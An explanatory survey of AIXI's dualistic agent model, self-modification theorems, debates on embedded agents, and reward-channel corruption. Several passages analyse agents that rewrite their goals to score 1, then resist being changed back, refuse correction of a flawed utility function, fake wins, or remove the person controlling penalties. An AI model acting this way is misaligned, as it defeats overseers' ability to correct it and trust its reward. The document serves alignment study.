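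This causes trouble even if nothing interferes with the agent. Suppose two AIXI agents play a game against each other. Each is part of the other's environment, so each agent's true environment is outside its hypothesis class. The theorem that AIXI's predictions converge to the true probabilities requires the true environment to have some weight in the prior, a condition known as a *grain of truth*. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that the theorem therefore does not apply. The two agents might still learn to predict each other, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

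A computable version of AIXI has a similar problem for a different reason. Soares considers a predictor that is limited to programs below a certain length that take at most *t* steps per turn. The predictor has to run many such programs, so it needs more than *t* steps per turn, and so does any world that contains it. The predictor therefore assigns zero probability to the world it is in.

Researchers have since relaxed some of these assumptions separately. One variant of AIXI uses a mathematical device called a reflective oracle to include agents like itself in its hypothesis class, but it still treats its policy as separate from the environment. Another, joint AIXI, has a single prior over both actions and percepts, but its own behaviour remains outside its hypothesis class.

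### Where the word "dualistic" comes from

Hutter called the arrangement the "cybernetic agent model". Researchers were looking for alternatives before they called it dualistic. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes a framework that Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed in 2012, in which the environment computes the agent and may replace it with a new one at every step. The framework makes almost no assumptions about how an agent fits into its world, so Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it is useful as a theory of intelligence.

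The comparison with René Descartes, who held that the mind is distinct from the body, comes from online forum posts, where Rob Bensinger and Nate Soares made the case for it in 2014. Both then worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies the risks of advanced AI. They called an agent Cartesian if it treats its own reasoning as separate from the physical world and connected to it only through a few fixed channels. Their criticism concerns what the agent can form hypotheses about and does not require the agent to be conscious. Soares's 2015 report put the criticism in more technical terms, describing an "impregnable separation" with two slits, one for percepts and one for actions.

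Hutter has come to use the same vocabulary. His 2015 paper with Everitt and Leike contrasts the dualistic model with a "physicalistic" one, in which the environment contains the agent. Ten years later, Wyeth and Hutter call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist". But definitions of dualism vary. Everitt and colleagues define it by how the agent and the environment can influence each other. Demski and Garrabrant add that a dualistic agent has to be larger than its environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which Hutter also co-wrote, prefers the term "decoupled" and applies it to agents whose beliefs about their own actions are independent of their beliefs about the environment. Such an agent can predict its own future actions, as long as it doesn't treat them as evidence about the world.

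### What ordinary reinforcement learning shares

The standard theory of reinforcement learning makes some of these assumptions too. It usually models the environment as a *Markov decision process*, in which the next observation and reward depend only on the present observation and the agent's action. As in AIXI's model, they do not depend on the agent's program or beliefs, and nothing in the model can rewrite the learning algorithm. A neural network's internal settings change during training, but by a rule that the designers fixed in advance.

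Ordinary learners do not need AIXI's perfect memory, because in this model they can forget everything before the present observation. However, the theory usually ignores the time they spend calculating, because it assumes that the environment waits for each action. This assumption can hold for a simulated game, but not for a robot that must act before it falls over.

Unlike AIXI, any learner that runs on a real computer is computable, so a computable world can contain it. But a weaker version of the problem remains. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes that Markov decision processes require the agent to be more powerful than its environment. A learner's behaviour depends on its past experience, not just the latest observation, so an environment that contains another learner generally does not fit the model. This assumption fails, for example, when two chess programs train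 against each other. AIXI's environments can depend on the whole history, so it can represent opponents that learn, as long as they are easier to compute than AIXI itself.

How much these assumptions matter depends on the task. Everitt and colleagues consider the dualistic model accurate for programs that play chess, Go or video games. The Atari 2600, a games console that researchers often use to test learning programs, has only 128 bytes of memory, which is too little to hold a copy of a modern learning program, and its games have no way to edit one. The model fits less well when a machine has to check, repair or upgrade itself, which in 2015 was mostly a concern for distant space probes and robots in places too dangerous for people. It also fits poorly when a program can control the computer it runs on, because the program can then change its own files.

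## Why AIXI cannot modify itself, and what happens when a real machine can

AIXI cannot modify itself because of how it is defined. In its equation, an action can change what AIXI will observe and how much reward it will get, but no action can change its policy, just as no move in chess changes how the bishop moves.

Unlike AIXI, a machine that runs an approximation of AIXI can modify itself. Its program is stored in memory chips, and anything that can reach the chips, including the machine's own robot arm, can change the program. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, mention a humanoid robot that plugs itself into a terminal to patch its code, and a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer. Both actions change how the machine will choose later actions, whether or not anyone intended the change. AIXI's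 theorems apply to whatever follows the equation, so they stop applying to the machine once such a change occurs.

In Muehlhauser's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau lists what a designer must assume to use the dualistic model safely. The robot's skull and brain must never break or age, and drugs, heat, acceleration and magnetic fields must have no effect on them. If one of these assumptions fails, the agent may compute its actions differently from how it planned to. Orseau adds that source code is even easier to tamper with than a human brain, and he expects advanced systems to face a huge number of tampering attempts.

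### Actions that also choose the next policy

To study such changes, Everitt and colleagues let the agent choose a pair at each step *t*:

$$a_t=(\check{a}_t,\ \pi_{t+1})$$

The first part is a *world action*, the kind AIXI sends to its environment. The second part specifies the policy that will choose at the next step. An agent that always specifies its current policy never modifies itself, and if it can specify no other policy, the model reduces to the ordinary one.

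The agent picks from a set of names because it cannot pick from all policies. A policy is a function of histories, and histories in this model include the policies chosen so far, so there are always more policies than actions the agent could use to pick them. If the names are computer programs, for example, some policies have no name.

In a variant of the model, the agent chooses its next utility function instead of its next policy. It then acts to maximise the new function, so changing its goal also changes its behaviour. A utility function here gives every history a score between 0 and 1. AIXI corresponds to the special case in which the score is the latest reward.

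The model gives the agent more power than a real machine would have. The agent can make any modification at any step, and it knows what each one does. Everitt and colleagues chose this because, if an agent with every opportunity to harm itself declines, an agent with fewer opportunities should be safe too. They also assume that the agent's predictions and scores depend only on world actions and percepts, not on the modifications. In the model, nobody else can edit the agent's program or reverse its edits.

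### Three ways to value a modification

AIXI's equation gives no value to the second half of the pair, so a designer has to decide how the agent should value it. Everitt and colleagues compare three *value functions*, each of which gives the expected discounted utility of an action after a history:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{hedonistic:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\,[\,u_{t+1}(h')+\gamma V^{\pi}(h')\,]\\
\text{ignorant:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\,[\,u_{t}(h')+\gamma V^{\pi}(h')\,]\\
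\text{realistic:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\,[\,u_{t}(h')+\gamma V^{\pi_{t+1}}(h')\,]
\end{aligned}
$$

Here *h*′ is the history after the next percept, 𝔼 is the average over possible percepts, γ is the discount factor, and *V* is the value of everything that follows. A hedonistic agent scores the future with whatever utility function it will have by then. Ignorant and realistic agents both score it with their present utility function. An ignorant agent assumes its present policy will make all later choices, even if it has just named a different one, while a realistic agent expects the policy it names to take over.

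Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent's normal action earns 0.5 at every step. Continuing forever is worth 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405 + … = 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5. Another action earns 0.6 once but damages the program, leaving a policy that earns 0 from then on. The ignorant agent values this action at 0.6 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.1 and takes it, while the realistic agent values it at 0.6 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.6 and keeps its normal action.

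The agent could also earn 0.5 once and then switch to a utility function that scores every history 1. Suppose it then stops doing anything useful, so its original utility function would give it 0 at every later step.

| Option | Hedonistic value | Ignorant value | Realistic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep earning 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Earn 0.6 once, then run a policy that earns 0 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 0.6 |
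| Earn 0.5 once, then score everything as 1 | 10 | 5 | 0.5 |

The ignorant agent values the last option exactly as much as carrying on normally, so it might choose either.

### The hedonistic agent changes its goal

Everitt and colleagues prove that it is optimal for a hedonistic agent to give itself a utility function that always returns 1. No utility function returns more than 1 per step, so no policy can be worth more than 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ). An agent that scores everything as 1 reaches this maximum whatever it does. The result still holds if the agent correctly foresees how the change will affect its later choices.

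Their example is a chess agent that plays through a text interface. A bug in the interface lets the agent replace its utility function by typing a command. The designers hoped the agent would look for good moves, but a hedonistic agent types the command and then only has to keep anyone from changing the function back. In the worst case, it would pursue only its own survival and be hard to stop. In a milder case, it would be indifferent to being switched off.

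Everitt and colleagues warn that designers could create a hedonistic agent by making it optimise its current utility at each step, as is common in reinforcement learning. AIXI is not hedonistic in this sense, because its equation sums all future rewards by one fixed rule.

### Why a dualistic agent is indifferent to changes in itself

The theorem about ignorant agents shows that the ignorant value function gives the same value to two policies that take the same world action but name different successors. The next percept has the same probabilities under both policies because the world action is the same, and its utility is the same because utility does not depend on modifications. The agent also assumes that its present policy will make every later choice, whichever successor it names, so all later terms are the same too.

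An ignorant agent therefore has no incentive to damage itself or to avoid doing so. The theorem shows only that it *may* modify itself, and that its calculation does not rule out a disastrous successor.

Everitt and colleagues write that agents with a dualistic world view are typically ignorant. AIXI fits this description because its equation assumes that it will make every later choice by the same calculation. An agent inside the world that plans this way gives an action the same value whether or not the action also rewrites the agent's program.

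Knowing more about its own hardware would not necessarily fix the agent because, as Everitt and colleagues point out, an agent could have a world model that includes self-modification and still use the ignorant value function.

An indifferent agent can be told to stay as it is whenever two options have equal value. This protects it in a model where it can combine any world action with any successor, because it can take the useful action without the harmful change. In a physical machine, the action and the change may be inseparable. The action with a reward of 0.6 also damages the program, and the rule does not prevent it because the option's total value is 5.1, while the alternative's is 5.

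### Why a realistic agent leaves its goals alone

Bill Hibbard had already proved in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that an agent with a realistic value function has no need to modify itself. In his setup, a policy maps each history to an action and to the policy that will take over next. The agent chooses the pair with the highest value, and changes its policy only for a strict improvement. The proof is by contradiction. If some other policy were strictly better after an action, it would also have to be strictly better after at least one of the observations that could follow. But after that observation, the original policy would choose the best available pair of action and successor policy, so no other policy could be strictly better. The proof assumes a constant discount factor and an environment that can neither read nor write the agent's program.

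Everitt and colleagues remove the rule about strict improvement. They show that if the initial policy maximises the realistic value function, every policy the agent later adopts will also act optimally by the *original* utility function. The proof follows the agent's life step by step:

1. The initial policy acts optimally, by assumption.
2. Suppose the policy at a later step also acts optimally, but names a successor that would act badly after some possible next percept.
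3. The agent could have taken the same world action and named the initial policy instead. This would be at least as good after every percept, and better after the one in question.
4. The agent gives every percept some probability, so this alternative has a strictly higher expected value. Naming the bad successor was therefore not optimal, which contradicts the assumption.

The agent may still switch to a faster program that makes equally good choices. It may even adopt a program that would behave badly after histories its own behaviour never brings about. In the chess example, a realistic agent does not use the command that sets its utility to 1, because it foresees that its later self would stop trying to win, which is a worse outcome under its present utility function.

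The theorem covers changes to the agent's policy and utility function, but not changes to its percepts. The same chess agent might still edit the chess program so that it reports wins, because its utility function would score those false reports as real wins.

The guarantee also has drawbacks. If the designers made a mistake in the original utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. An agent whose utility function is supposed to improve as it learns about human values would rather modify itself to stop learning, because it judges the future by its present utility function. If designers add random exploration to stop an agent from settling on a wrong model of the world, the agent may remove it because exploring lowers its expected utility.

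Exact optimality also matters. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) extends the model to agents that are not perfectly rational. Suppose an agent accepts any choice whose value is within 0.01 of the best. With a discount factor of 0.9, a loss 22 steps from now counts for about a tenth as much as the same loss today, so the agent may modify itself into a successor that will lose 0.1 at that step. If it could not modify itself, it would apply the 0.01 limit afresh at every step and reject that loss when the time came.

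### An offer to become a simpleton

A realistic agent can still choose to ruin its own mind if it receives reward for doing so. In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) divide an agent into an executor and the code it runs. The executor can carry out any calculation instantly, and nothing can alter it. At each step the code outputs an action and the code for the next step. The agent judges the future by its current utility function but expects the new code to make the choices, so it is realistic in the sense of Everitt and colleagues.

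Orseau and Ring argue that such an agent never needs to change its own code as long as the environment cannot see that code. If a better program exists, the agent can simulate it and take the same action. They present this as an informal argument, not a full proof.

They then let the environment read the agent's code and test the agent with what they call the Simpleton Gambit. A scientist you trust completely offers you an operation that will make you happy forever but as intelligent as a stone, with a small chance that it will go wrong. A reinforcement learner is offered a constant reward of 1 if it becomes a program that always takes the same action.

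Orseau and Ring calculate when a reinforcement learner will accept. Let *p* be the probability that the offer is genuine and $\bar r$ the average reward the agent would earn by refusing a genuine offer. They make the case for accepting as weak as possible: if the offer is false, accepting earns nothing and refusing earns the maximum reward at every step. Even so, accepting has the higher value when

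$$p>1-p+\bar r\,p,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

An agent with an average reward of 0.5 accepts if it is more than two-thirds sure that the offer is genuine. If its average is already 0.9, it needs to be about 91% sure.

This is consistent with the theorem about realistic agents, because Everitt and colleagues assume that percepts do not depend on modifications, whereas the scientist gives the agent reward for modifying itself. The reinforcement learner accepts the offer because its present goal is to receive as much reward as possible. But the result limits how far the theorem applies to a world where other people can inspect an agent's program and make it offers.

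Orseau and Ring conclude that an agent that seeks knowledge would also accept becoming a simpleton if that were the only way to keep getting new information. An agent with a specific goal would accept for some goals, once it had run out of other ways to reach them. They are unsure about an agent that wants to predict its observations, because it would learn to predict well anyway. Only an agent that values nothing except keeping its code unchanged is certain to refuse.

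The gambit also makes it hard to define good behaviour. An agent that always refuses loses out when the offer is genuine, and one that accepts may get no reward forever if the scientist was lying, so no reinforcement learner can be optimal in every environment. The usual test of optimality compares the agent with a fully informed agent that has the same history. If the agent turns itself into a simpleton on the first step, the informed agent has to do so too, and the two then behave identically, so the simpleton passes the test. Orseau and Ring looked for a better definition but could not find one without problems of its own.

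### Demanding a proof before each change

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine* has access to its own source code from the start. It can rewrite any part of it, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. The proof must show that switching now is better than continuing to search for other rewrites. Schmidhuber takes this to mean that the machine cannot get stuck with a minor improvement when waiting would provably have been better. AIXI*tl* also relies on proofs, but its method of searching for them is fixed, while a Gödel machine can improve its own. A Gödel machine uses its current utility function to judge changes to that function, as a realistic agent does.

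Orseau told Muehlhauser that he considers the Gödel machine a very nice design but not formal enough to show whether it works. He also thinks the search would take too long. A method that tests candidate programs by running them already takes exponential time, and the Gödel machine must also search for a proof about each one. One could limit the proofs to simulations of the near future, but Orseau says the result would look much like an approximation of AIXI.

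A machine that reasons about its successors also runs into logical limits. In *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) study agents that require a proof before approving a modification. If such an agent's reasoning about itself is too powerful, it becomes inconsistent and may approve obviously bad changes, while reasoning that is too weak leaves it unable to approve obviously good ones. The difficulty comes from Gödel's theorem that a sufficiently strong consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency, so an agent that trusts only what it can prove has trouble trusting a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

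*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general limit. It considers any *gate*, a program that examines a proposed update and always stops with a yes or a no. For any such gate, one can construct an update that runs the gate on the update itself, then behaves badly if the gate accepts and well if it rejects. The gate is wrong about this update either way, so no gate can accept exactly the updates that are real improvements. The limit still holds if the gate can use randomness and err up to a third of the time. A gate that demands a proof within a time limit can avoid bad updates, but only by refusing some good ones.

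Moser and colleagues show that the guarantee returns if the gate judges a limited number of proposals by a test of limited length, but the guarantee then covers only performance on the test. They construct a series of updates that each raise the test score and lower the agent's real performance. The realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues avoids this problem only because the model lets it compute exact expected utilities.

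### The argument over a physical AIXI

An approximation of AIXI in a robot body would be part of the world, although AIXI's equation places the agent outside it. Soares and Bensinger argued in 2014 that such a machine could never understand its own destruction. It might drop an anvil on its head to see what would happen, because none of its hypotheses connects the machine under the anvil with the calculation that chooses its actions. According to Soares, it would not pay a penny to protect its program from a cosmic ray.

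One doubter tried to refute Soares's claim about the boundary by describing a program that AIXI could learn. The program would simulate the physics of the whole room, including the robot's camera, motors and circuits. But at each step, it would have to write the action AIXI is considering onto the simulated output wire. Even if a simulated laser cut the robot's processor in half, the next action would still appear on the wire. The doubter concluded that Soares was right.

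Soares also designed a game that AIXI*tl* cannot win, no matter how long it trains. A robot called Rob carries cargo worth $1, and another robot, Omega, carries cargo worth $100. Omega will trade only if it reads the first eight memory registers of Rob's computer and finds a simple program there that is certain to hand over Rob's cargo. A short program written for the purpose wins easily. AIXI*tl* controls only the register that holds its output, so it can never arrange the others as Omega requires.

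A critic replied that AIXI*tl* could run inside a larger program that treats its output as new code for the robot, runs that code, and then restores AIXI*tl* from a backup. The robot could then rewrite itself and might win the game, but AIXI*tl* would not know that it depended on the backup or have any control over it. Soares had considered connecting the output directly to the robot's program, but he said the result would no longer be AIXI*tl*, so the theorems about AIXI*tl* would not apply. Another participant expected such a robot to replace itself almost immediately with something useless, because it would start out knowing nothing about programming itself. The same would be true of any other agent that began without knowledge of its situation.

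Defenders of AIXI make a stronger case about physical destruction. Orseau notes that even in the dualistic model, the environment can include the robot's body, apart from its brain. The agent can then predict that a falling anvil will destroy its sensors and motors, leaving it unable to act or receive reward. AIXI can also consider worlds where its actions stop having any effect, or where its percepts stop. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the end of percepts as death. A participant in the debate who had discussed the problem with Hutter reported that Hutter expected it not to matter in practice, because an agent with a camera would watch itself act and form a model of its own hardware.

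In *responses to all criticisms of aixi* (2025), Cole Wyeth agrees that AIXI assumes it is not part of its environment and that we cannot count on it to learn to protect itself. But he says he has never seen a rigorous argument that it would destroy itself. He expects an approximation of AIXI to form many accurate beliefs about its hardware, and perhaps to conclude that the hardware is running a program that seeks the same rewards. It might then defend the computer as it would defend an ally.

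Wyeth also discusses an argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that too much knowledge of physics could be harmful. The machine might find that the simplest explanation of its actions is that the computer produces them. A program that simulates the computer and ignores the actions AIXI gives it as input would then fit the whole history. Christiano expects AIXI to become nihilistic, because nothing it considered doing would seem to make a difference. But in AIXI's equation, such a program adds the same amount to the value of every action. The choice would therefore depend on the remaining programs, even very improbable ones, so the machine might act strangely instead of giving up.

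### Whether experience could teach it to be careful

AIXI doesn't have to understand self-modification to avoid it. It only has to expect little reward afterwards. In the earlier example, the ignorant agent valued the harmful action at 5.1 because it expected to keep earning 0.5 at every later step. Suppose AIXI gives probability *p* to the hypothesis that nothing it does after this action will earn any reward. The action is then worth

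$$0.6+0.9\times5\times(1-p)=5.1-4.5\,p.$$

This falls below 5 when *p* exceeds 1/45 (about 2.2%). If AIXI is certain of the danger, it computes 0.6, like the realistic agent, though for a different reason.

Defenders suggest raising this probability through training. If reward drops whenever the robot gets close to fire, acid or a cliff edge, AIXI should favour a short hypothesis such as "damage to the body lowers reward" over a longer one that lists every known danger and makes an exception for anvils. Bensinger agrees that AIXI would generalise very well but doubts that it would learn the intended lesson. Small penalties near a cliff do not rule out a large reward at the bottom, and an agent that values information might jump to find out. AIXI might also notice that a person causes the penalties by pressing a button, and conclude that the cliff would be harmless if the person were gone.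 For the same reason, he expects AIXI to learn only the upgrades its trainers reward, without understanding that an upgrade would improve its later choices.

The first fatal mistake is the hardest to avoid, because the agent has no earlier experience of the same kind to learn from. Suppose AIXI compares an ordinary hypothesis with one that adds the exception that there will be no more reward after this particular action. Both fit the history equally well, so their relative probability depends only on their lengths. If the exception takes 5 extra bits to describe, its probability is 1/33, or about 3%, and AIXI refuses the action. With 6 extra bits, the probability is 1/65, or about 1.5%, and AIXI takes it. Six bits is very little for describing an action and its consequence, so without related evidence, such as the sight of other machines breaking, AIXI would probably accept the extra 0.1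 and never get a chance to correct the mistake.

Experience is even less helpful if the damage changes the agent's choices but leaves its body working. Suppose a gambler drinks, bets badly, and reads a record of his bets the next morning. He learns that those bets lose money, but not that drinking caused him to make them. If he assumes he will always choose well, he will expect to bet better after the next drink. AIXI is in the same position if a temporary fault makes it act badly. Its hypotheses take its actions as given, so an ordinary environment already explains why those actions earned little reward. However often the fault occurs, the hypothesis that it is dangerous gains no extra support.

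Defenders object that any agent can fall victim to a danger that gives no warning. One participant in the 2014 debate remarked that his own children would have killed or maimed themselves without constant supervision. This is a fair reply to the anvil argument, and it applies to the realistic agent too, which avoids harmful modifications only because it is given the effect of each one in the model. Everitt and colleagues leave open how an agent would learn these effects for itself. But a realistic agent that did learn that a fault changes its later choices could include this in its plans, whereas AIXI has no way to represent it. It is less clear how often this would ruin a physical AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter looked for a solid formal proof that AIXI fails as an embedded agent but did not find one, and their own results are mixed.

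## What AIXI assumes about its reward signal

The square brackets in AIXI's equation contain the sum of future rewards, and the innermost sum excludes programs that don't reproduce the past rewards. Using rewards in these two ways relies on five assumptions about them.

| Assumption | Where it enters the equation |
|---|---|
| The reward is one bounded number per step | Each step has a single *r*, which takes one of a limited set of values |
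| The environment computes it, by a rule the agent doesn't know | *r* is part of the output of *q*, and the agent averages over every *q* that fits its history |
| The agent reads exactly the number that the environment sent | The same *r* appears in the output of *q* and in the square brackets |
| The agent's goal is the sum of these numbers and nothing they stand for | The square brackets contain only rewards |
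| Whoever supplies the rewards gives them for the right things | Nowhere |

### One bounded number per step

Hutter requires every reward to lie between 0 and a fixed maximum. Without a maximum, the expected total might not exist, because rewards could grow faster with program length than the programs' weights shrink. For example, a program 10 bits longer than another has about a thousandth of the weight but could give a million times the reward.

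If the agent lives forever, a limit on each reward is not enough to guarantee that a best policy exists. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of an agent that can claim a reward only once, and receives 1 − 1/*t* if it does so at step *t*. Waiting one more step always gives a slightly larger reward, so there is no best policy. A fixed last step or discounting removes the problem, but a limit on the total reward does not, since the total in this example is always below 1. According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), the Legg-Hutter intelligence score has such a limit as a technical condition and includes only environments whose rewards have a bounded sum.

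The chess program from earlier breaks Hutter's rule because it receives −1 for a loss. Adding 1 to every reward fixes this, so a loss brings 0, an ordinary move 1 and a win 2. If the agent's life has a fixed number of steps, the change raises every plan's total reward by the same amount, so AIXI's choices stay the same.

Using a single number also forces the designer to settle every trade-off in advance. Someone who wants a car to be both fast and safe has to decide how many minutes saved would justify a scratch. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of one received number. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* points out that the formal results on this hypothesis typically assume that the present situation contains everything relevant to the future, an assumption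 AIXI's model does not make.

### A number from an unknown source

AIXI starts out highly uncertain about both how its environment behaves and what the environment rewards, as Genewein and colleagues note. The equation doesn't treat these uncertainties separately, because the same program produces the observations and the rewards. One program might contain the rules of chess and give a reward of 1 for checkmate, while another contains the same rules and gives a 1 for capturing the queen. AIXI learns which is right the same way it learns its opponent's habits, by eliminating programs that get a percept wrong.

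In Hutter's model, the environment writes the reward on a tape and the agent reads it from that same tape, so nothing between them can change the number. If a faulty wire in a real machine turns a 0 into a 1, the wire is part of the environment in the model, and the reward is 1.

AIXI then adds up these numbers without interpreting them. Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, considers sending each reward as a binary number, one bit per step, with each bit counting as a separate reward. In binary, 100 means 4 and 011 means 3. But an agent that adds up the bits gets 1 from the first and 2 from the second, so it prefers the smaller number. Catt solves this by making each bit count half as much as the one before it.

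The last assumption is that people will reward roughly the right behavior. Hutter imagines a humanoid robot with AIXI as its brain, whose reward combines its own condition, such as its battery level, with rewards and punishments from teachers. He expects even crude teachers to be good enough if the reward is "biased in the 'right' direction". AIXI can't check whether it is, so if someone accidentally reversed the sign of the chess rewards, AIXI would try just as hard to lose.

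### What immunity to self-modification leaves exposed

The hedonistic agent of the previous section could get a perfect score by replacing its utility function with one that always returns 1. AIXI cannot do this because it has no editable goal and no internal register where it could write a higher reward.

AIXI can raise its reward only by acting on the environment. In a physical computer, the reward would be stored in a memory cell before the program read it. AIXI's model places that cell in the environment, along with the sensor, the wire, and the person with the button. Changing the number in the cell is then like any other action that affects future percepts. Although AIXI cannot represent a change to its own policy, it can represent a change to its next reward and learn from experience which actions cause one.

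The *reward channel* is everything between the event a reward is meant to mark and the number the agent receives. For the chess program, the channel starts with the position on the board and includes the code that checks for checkmate, the variable that stores the result, and the line of text that carries it. AIXI's model guarantees only that the agent reads the final number correctly.

Suppose a bug makes the interface print 1 after a certain illegal move. A program that correctly describes the interface includes the bug, and AIXI values the move by the rewards that follow it. AIXI could know that there was no checkmate and still prefer the illegal move, because checkmate is not part of its goal. AIXI might or might not search for such moves, but nothing in the equation penalizes them.

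### True reward and observed reward

To say that a reward is wrong, one needs a second number to compare it with. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, add one to the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which the agent moves between a finite number of *states*. Each state *s* has a true reward, marked with a dot, and an observed reward, marked with a hat:

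$$\hat R(s)=C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big)$$

The *corruption function* *C* maps the true reward to the reward the agent receives, and this mapping can vary by state. *C* leaves the reward unchanged in states where the reward channel works properly. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. In that state, *C* turns every true reward into 1.

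In 2016, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark described a real example, an agent they had trained on a boat-racing game. It found a lagoon where it could circle forever and hit the same targets, which earned it about 20% more points than a winning strategy, although it lost every race. The points were a poor measure of what the designers wanted, even though nobody had tampered with anything. The model treats bugs, sensor faults, badly chosen rewards and deliberate tampering alike, because they all make the observed reward differ from the true one. Random noise is a milder problem because it averages out over many visits, while the lagoon gives too much reward every time.

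Everitt and colleagues measure an agent by its *regret*, which is how much less true reward it earns than the best policy would if it knew the environment. They show that if any true reward can occur with any corruption, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror image that produces the same observations. Suppose the robot receives 0.6 per step for baking cakes and 1 for standing in the shower. The fault could be in the shower or in the kitchen:

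| | Observed reward | True reward if the shower is faulty | True reward if the kitchen is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bake cakes | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Stand in the shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The robot cannot tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both. The two true rewards in each row add up to 1, so its totals in the two worlds over 100 steps add up to 100 whatever it does. If it always bakes, it has no regret if the shower is faulty and a regret of 60 if the kitchen is. If it always showers, the regrets are reversed. The best it can do is divide its time equally, which gives a regret of 30 in either world.

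Everitt and colleagues admit that this result is not surprising, because they allowed the observed reward to have no connection with the true one. They then make the problem much easier by assuming that at most a few states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that many states have high true rewards. They test two Bayesian agents under these conditions. One maximises observed reward, as AIXI does. The other treats observed reward only as evidence and maximises expected true reward.

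Both agents can still fail almost completely. With ten states, two of which may be corrupt, each agent can lose 0.9 per step out of a possible 1. After visiting every state, the agent that seeks true reward settles on the state that looks best according to its prior. But the same observed rewards could come from a world in which that state has a true reward of 0.1 and another state has a true reward of 1. So giving an agent the right goal isn't enough if its only evidence comes from the channel that may be broken.

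### Assumptions that make the true reward learnable

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns the reward of a state only when it is in that state, so the robot's only evidence about the shower comes from a sensor that the shower has short-circuited. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider *decoupled* feedback, which lets the agent learn the reward of one state while in another. For example, the robot could ask somebody in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful.

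Suppose there are two rooms, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one room corrupts the readings the agent gets there. In each room, the agent gets a reading for both rooms, and both times the readings are 0 for the first room and 1 for the second. These readings must be correct, because they could be wrong only if both rooms were corrupt. An ordinary agent, which gets a reading only for the room it is in, would get a 0 in the first room and a 1 in the second, and could not rule out that both rooms are worth 0 or that both are worth 1.

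More generally, if at most *q* states are corrupt, the agent needs readings of each state from more than 2*q* others, so that the correct readings always outnumber the false ones. A single state known to be safe, such as the laboratory where the engineers built the robot, is also enough. Under either condition, the agent that seeks true reward can learn it, and its average regret falls to zero.

Everitt and colleagues think that stories about human life, or careful human judgements made in the laboratory, could meet these conditions. They are less hopeful about agents that infer goals by watching a person act, because these agents see only what the person does in the present situation. The conditions also assume that errors depend on where the agent is, so if people everywhere misjudge the value of cakes, the readings will agree but still be wrong.

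Decoupled feedback would not make AIXI behave as its designers want. AIXI could read every story about showers and form accurate beliefs about what people value, but it would still choose the shower if the reward signal were higher there. The guarantee applies only to an agent that maximises true reward, and AIXI's equation has no term for true reward.

An agent that can see only observed rewards can reduce the risk from corrupt ones by not aiming for the highest reward. In *quantilisation*, proposed by Jessica Taylor, the agent chooses at random among options whose observed reward is above some threshold. Everitt and colleagues show that if at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, and the other favourable conditions hold, a threshold of about 0.97 keeps the average regret to about 0.06 per step.

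They also tried this on a small grid with four goal tiles, each with a true reward of 0.9, and one corrupt tile with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. A standard learning algorithm earned an average observed reward of 0.92 but a true reward of only 0.01, because it spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. A quantilising agent with a threshold of 0.8 earned about the same observed reward and a true reward of 0.77, although its results varied widely between runs. With only one goal tile, its true reward dropped to 0.05. The method depends on good options being much more common than corrupt ones.

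These results are hard to transfer to AIXI, even apart from its goal, because they assume a finite set of states that the agent can revisit and recognise correctly. AIXI's model uses the complete history as its state, and Hutter points out that each history occurs at most once in the agent's life. Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens when there are infinitely many states, or when the signal indicating the agent's current state can also be corrupt.

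### Death and the zero point of reward

Adding 1 to every chess reward made no difference because every plan covered the same number of steps, but it can make a great difference if some plans end early. Martin and colleagues interpret any probability missing from AIXI's predictions as the chance that the agent dies, and prove that, in calculating value, death is equivalent to receiving a reward of 0 forever. The reward is 0 because steps that never happen add nothing to the sum, not because anyone chose that number.

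The one-line equation penalizes early endings even more, because it counts only programs that produce every percept up to step *m*. If a future ends before then, even the rewards before the end do not count. Martin and colleagues use a step-by-step definition of value in which those earlier rewards still count.

Suppose an agent has ten steps left with a reward of 0.4 at each, and can also end its life now. Continuing is worth 4 and ending is worth 0. After subtracting 1 from every reward, continuing is worth −6, but ending is still worth 0, so the agent prefers to end. Its choice stays the same only if the designer also subtracts 1 for each step it spends dead:

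| Rewards | Continue for ten steps | End now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 per step | 4 | 0 |
| 1 subtracted from each reward | −6 | 0 |
| 1 subtracted from each reward, and death given −1 per step | −6 | −10 |

In *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, Alexander and Hutter (2021) compare this to gambling. A gambler should never leave a free slot machine that always pays between 0 and 1 dollars, but should immediately leave one that always pays between −1 and 0.

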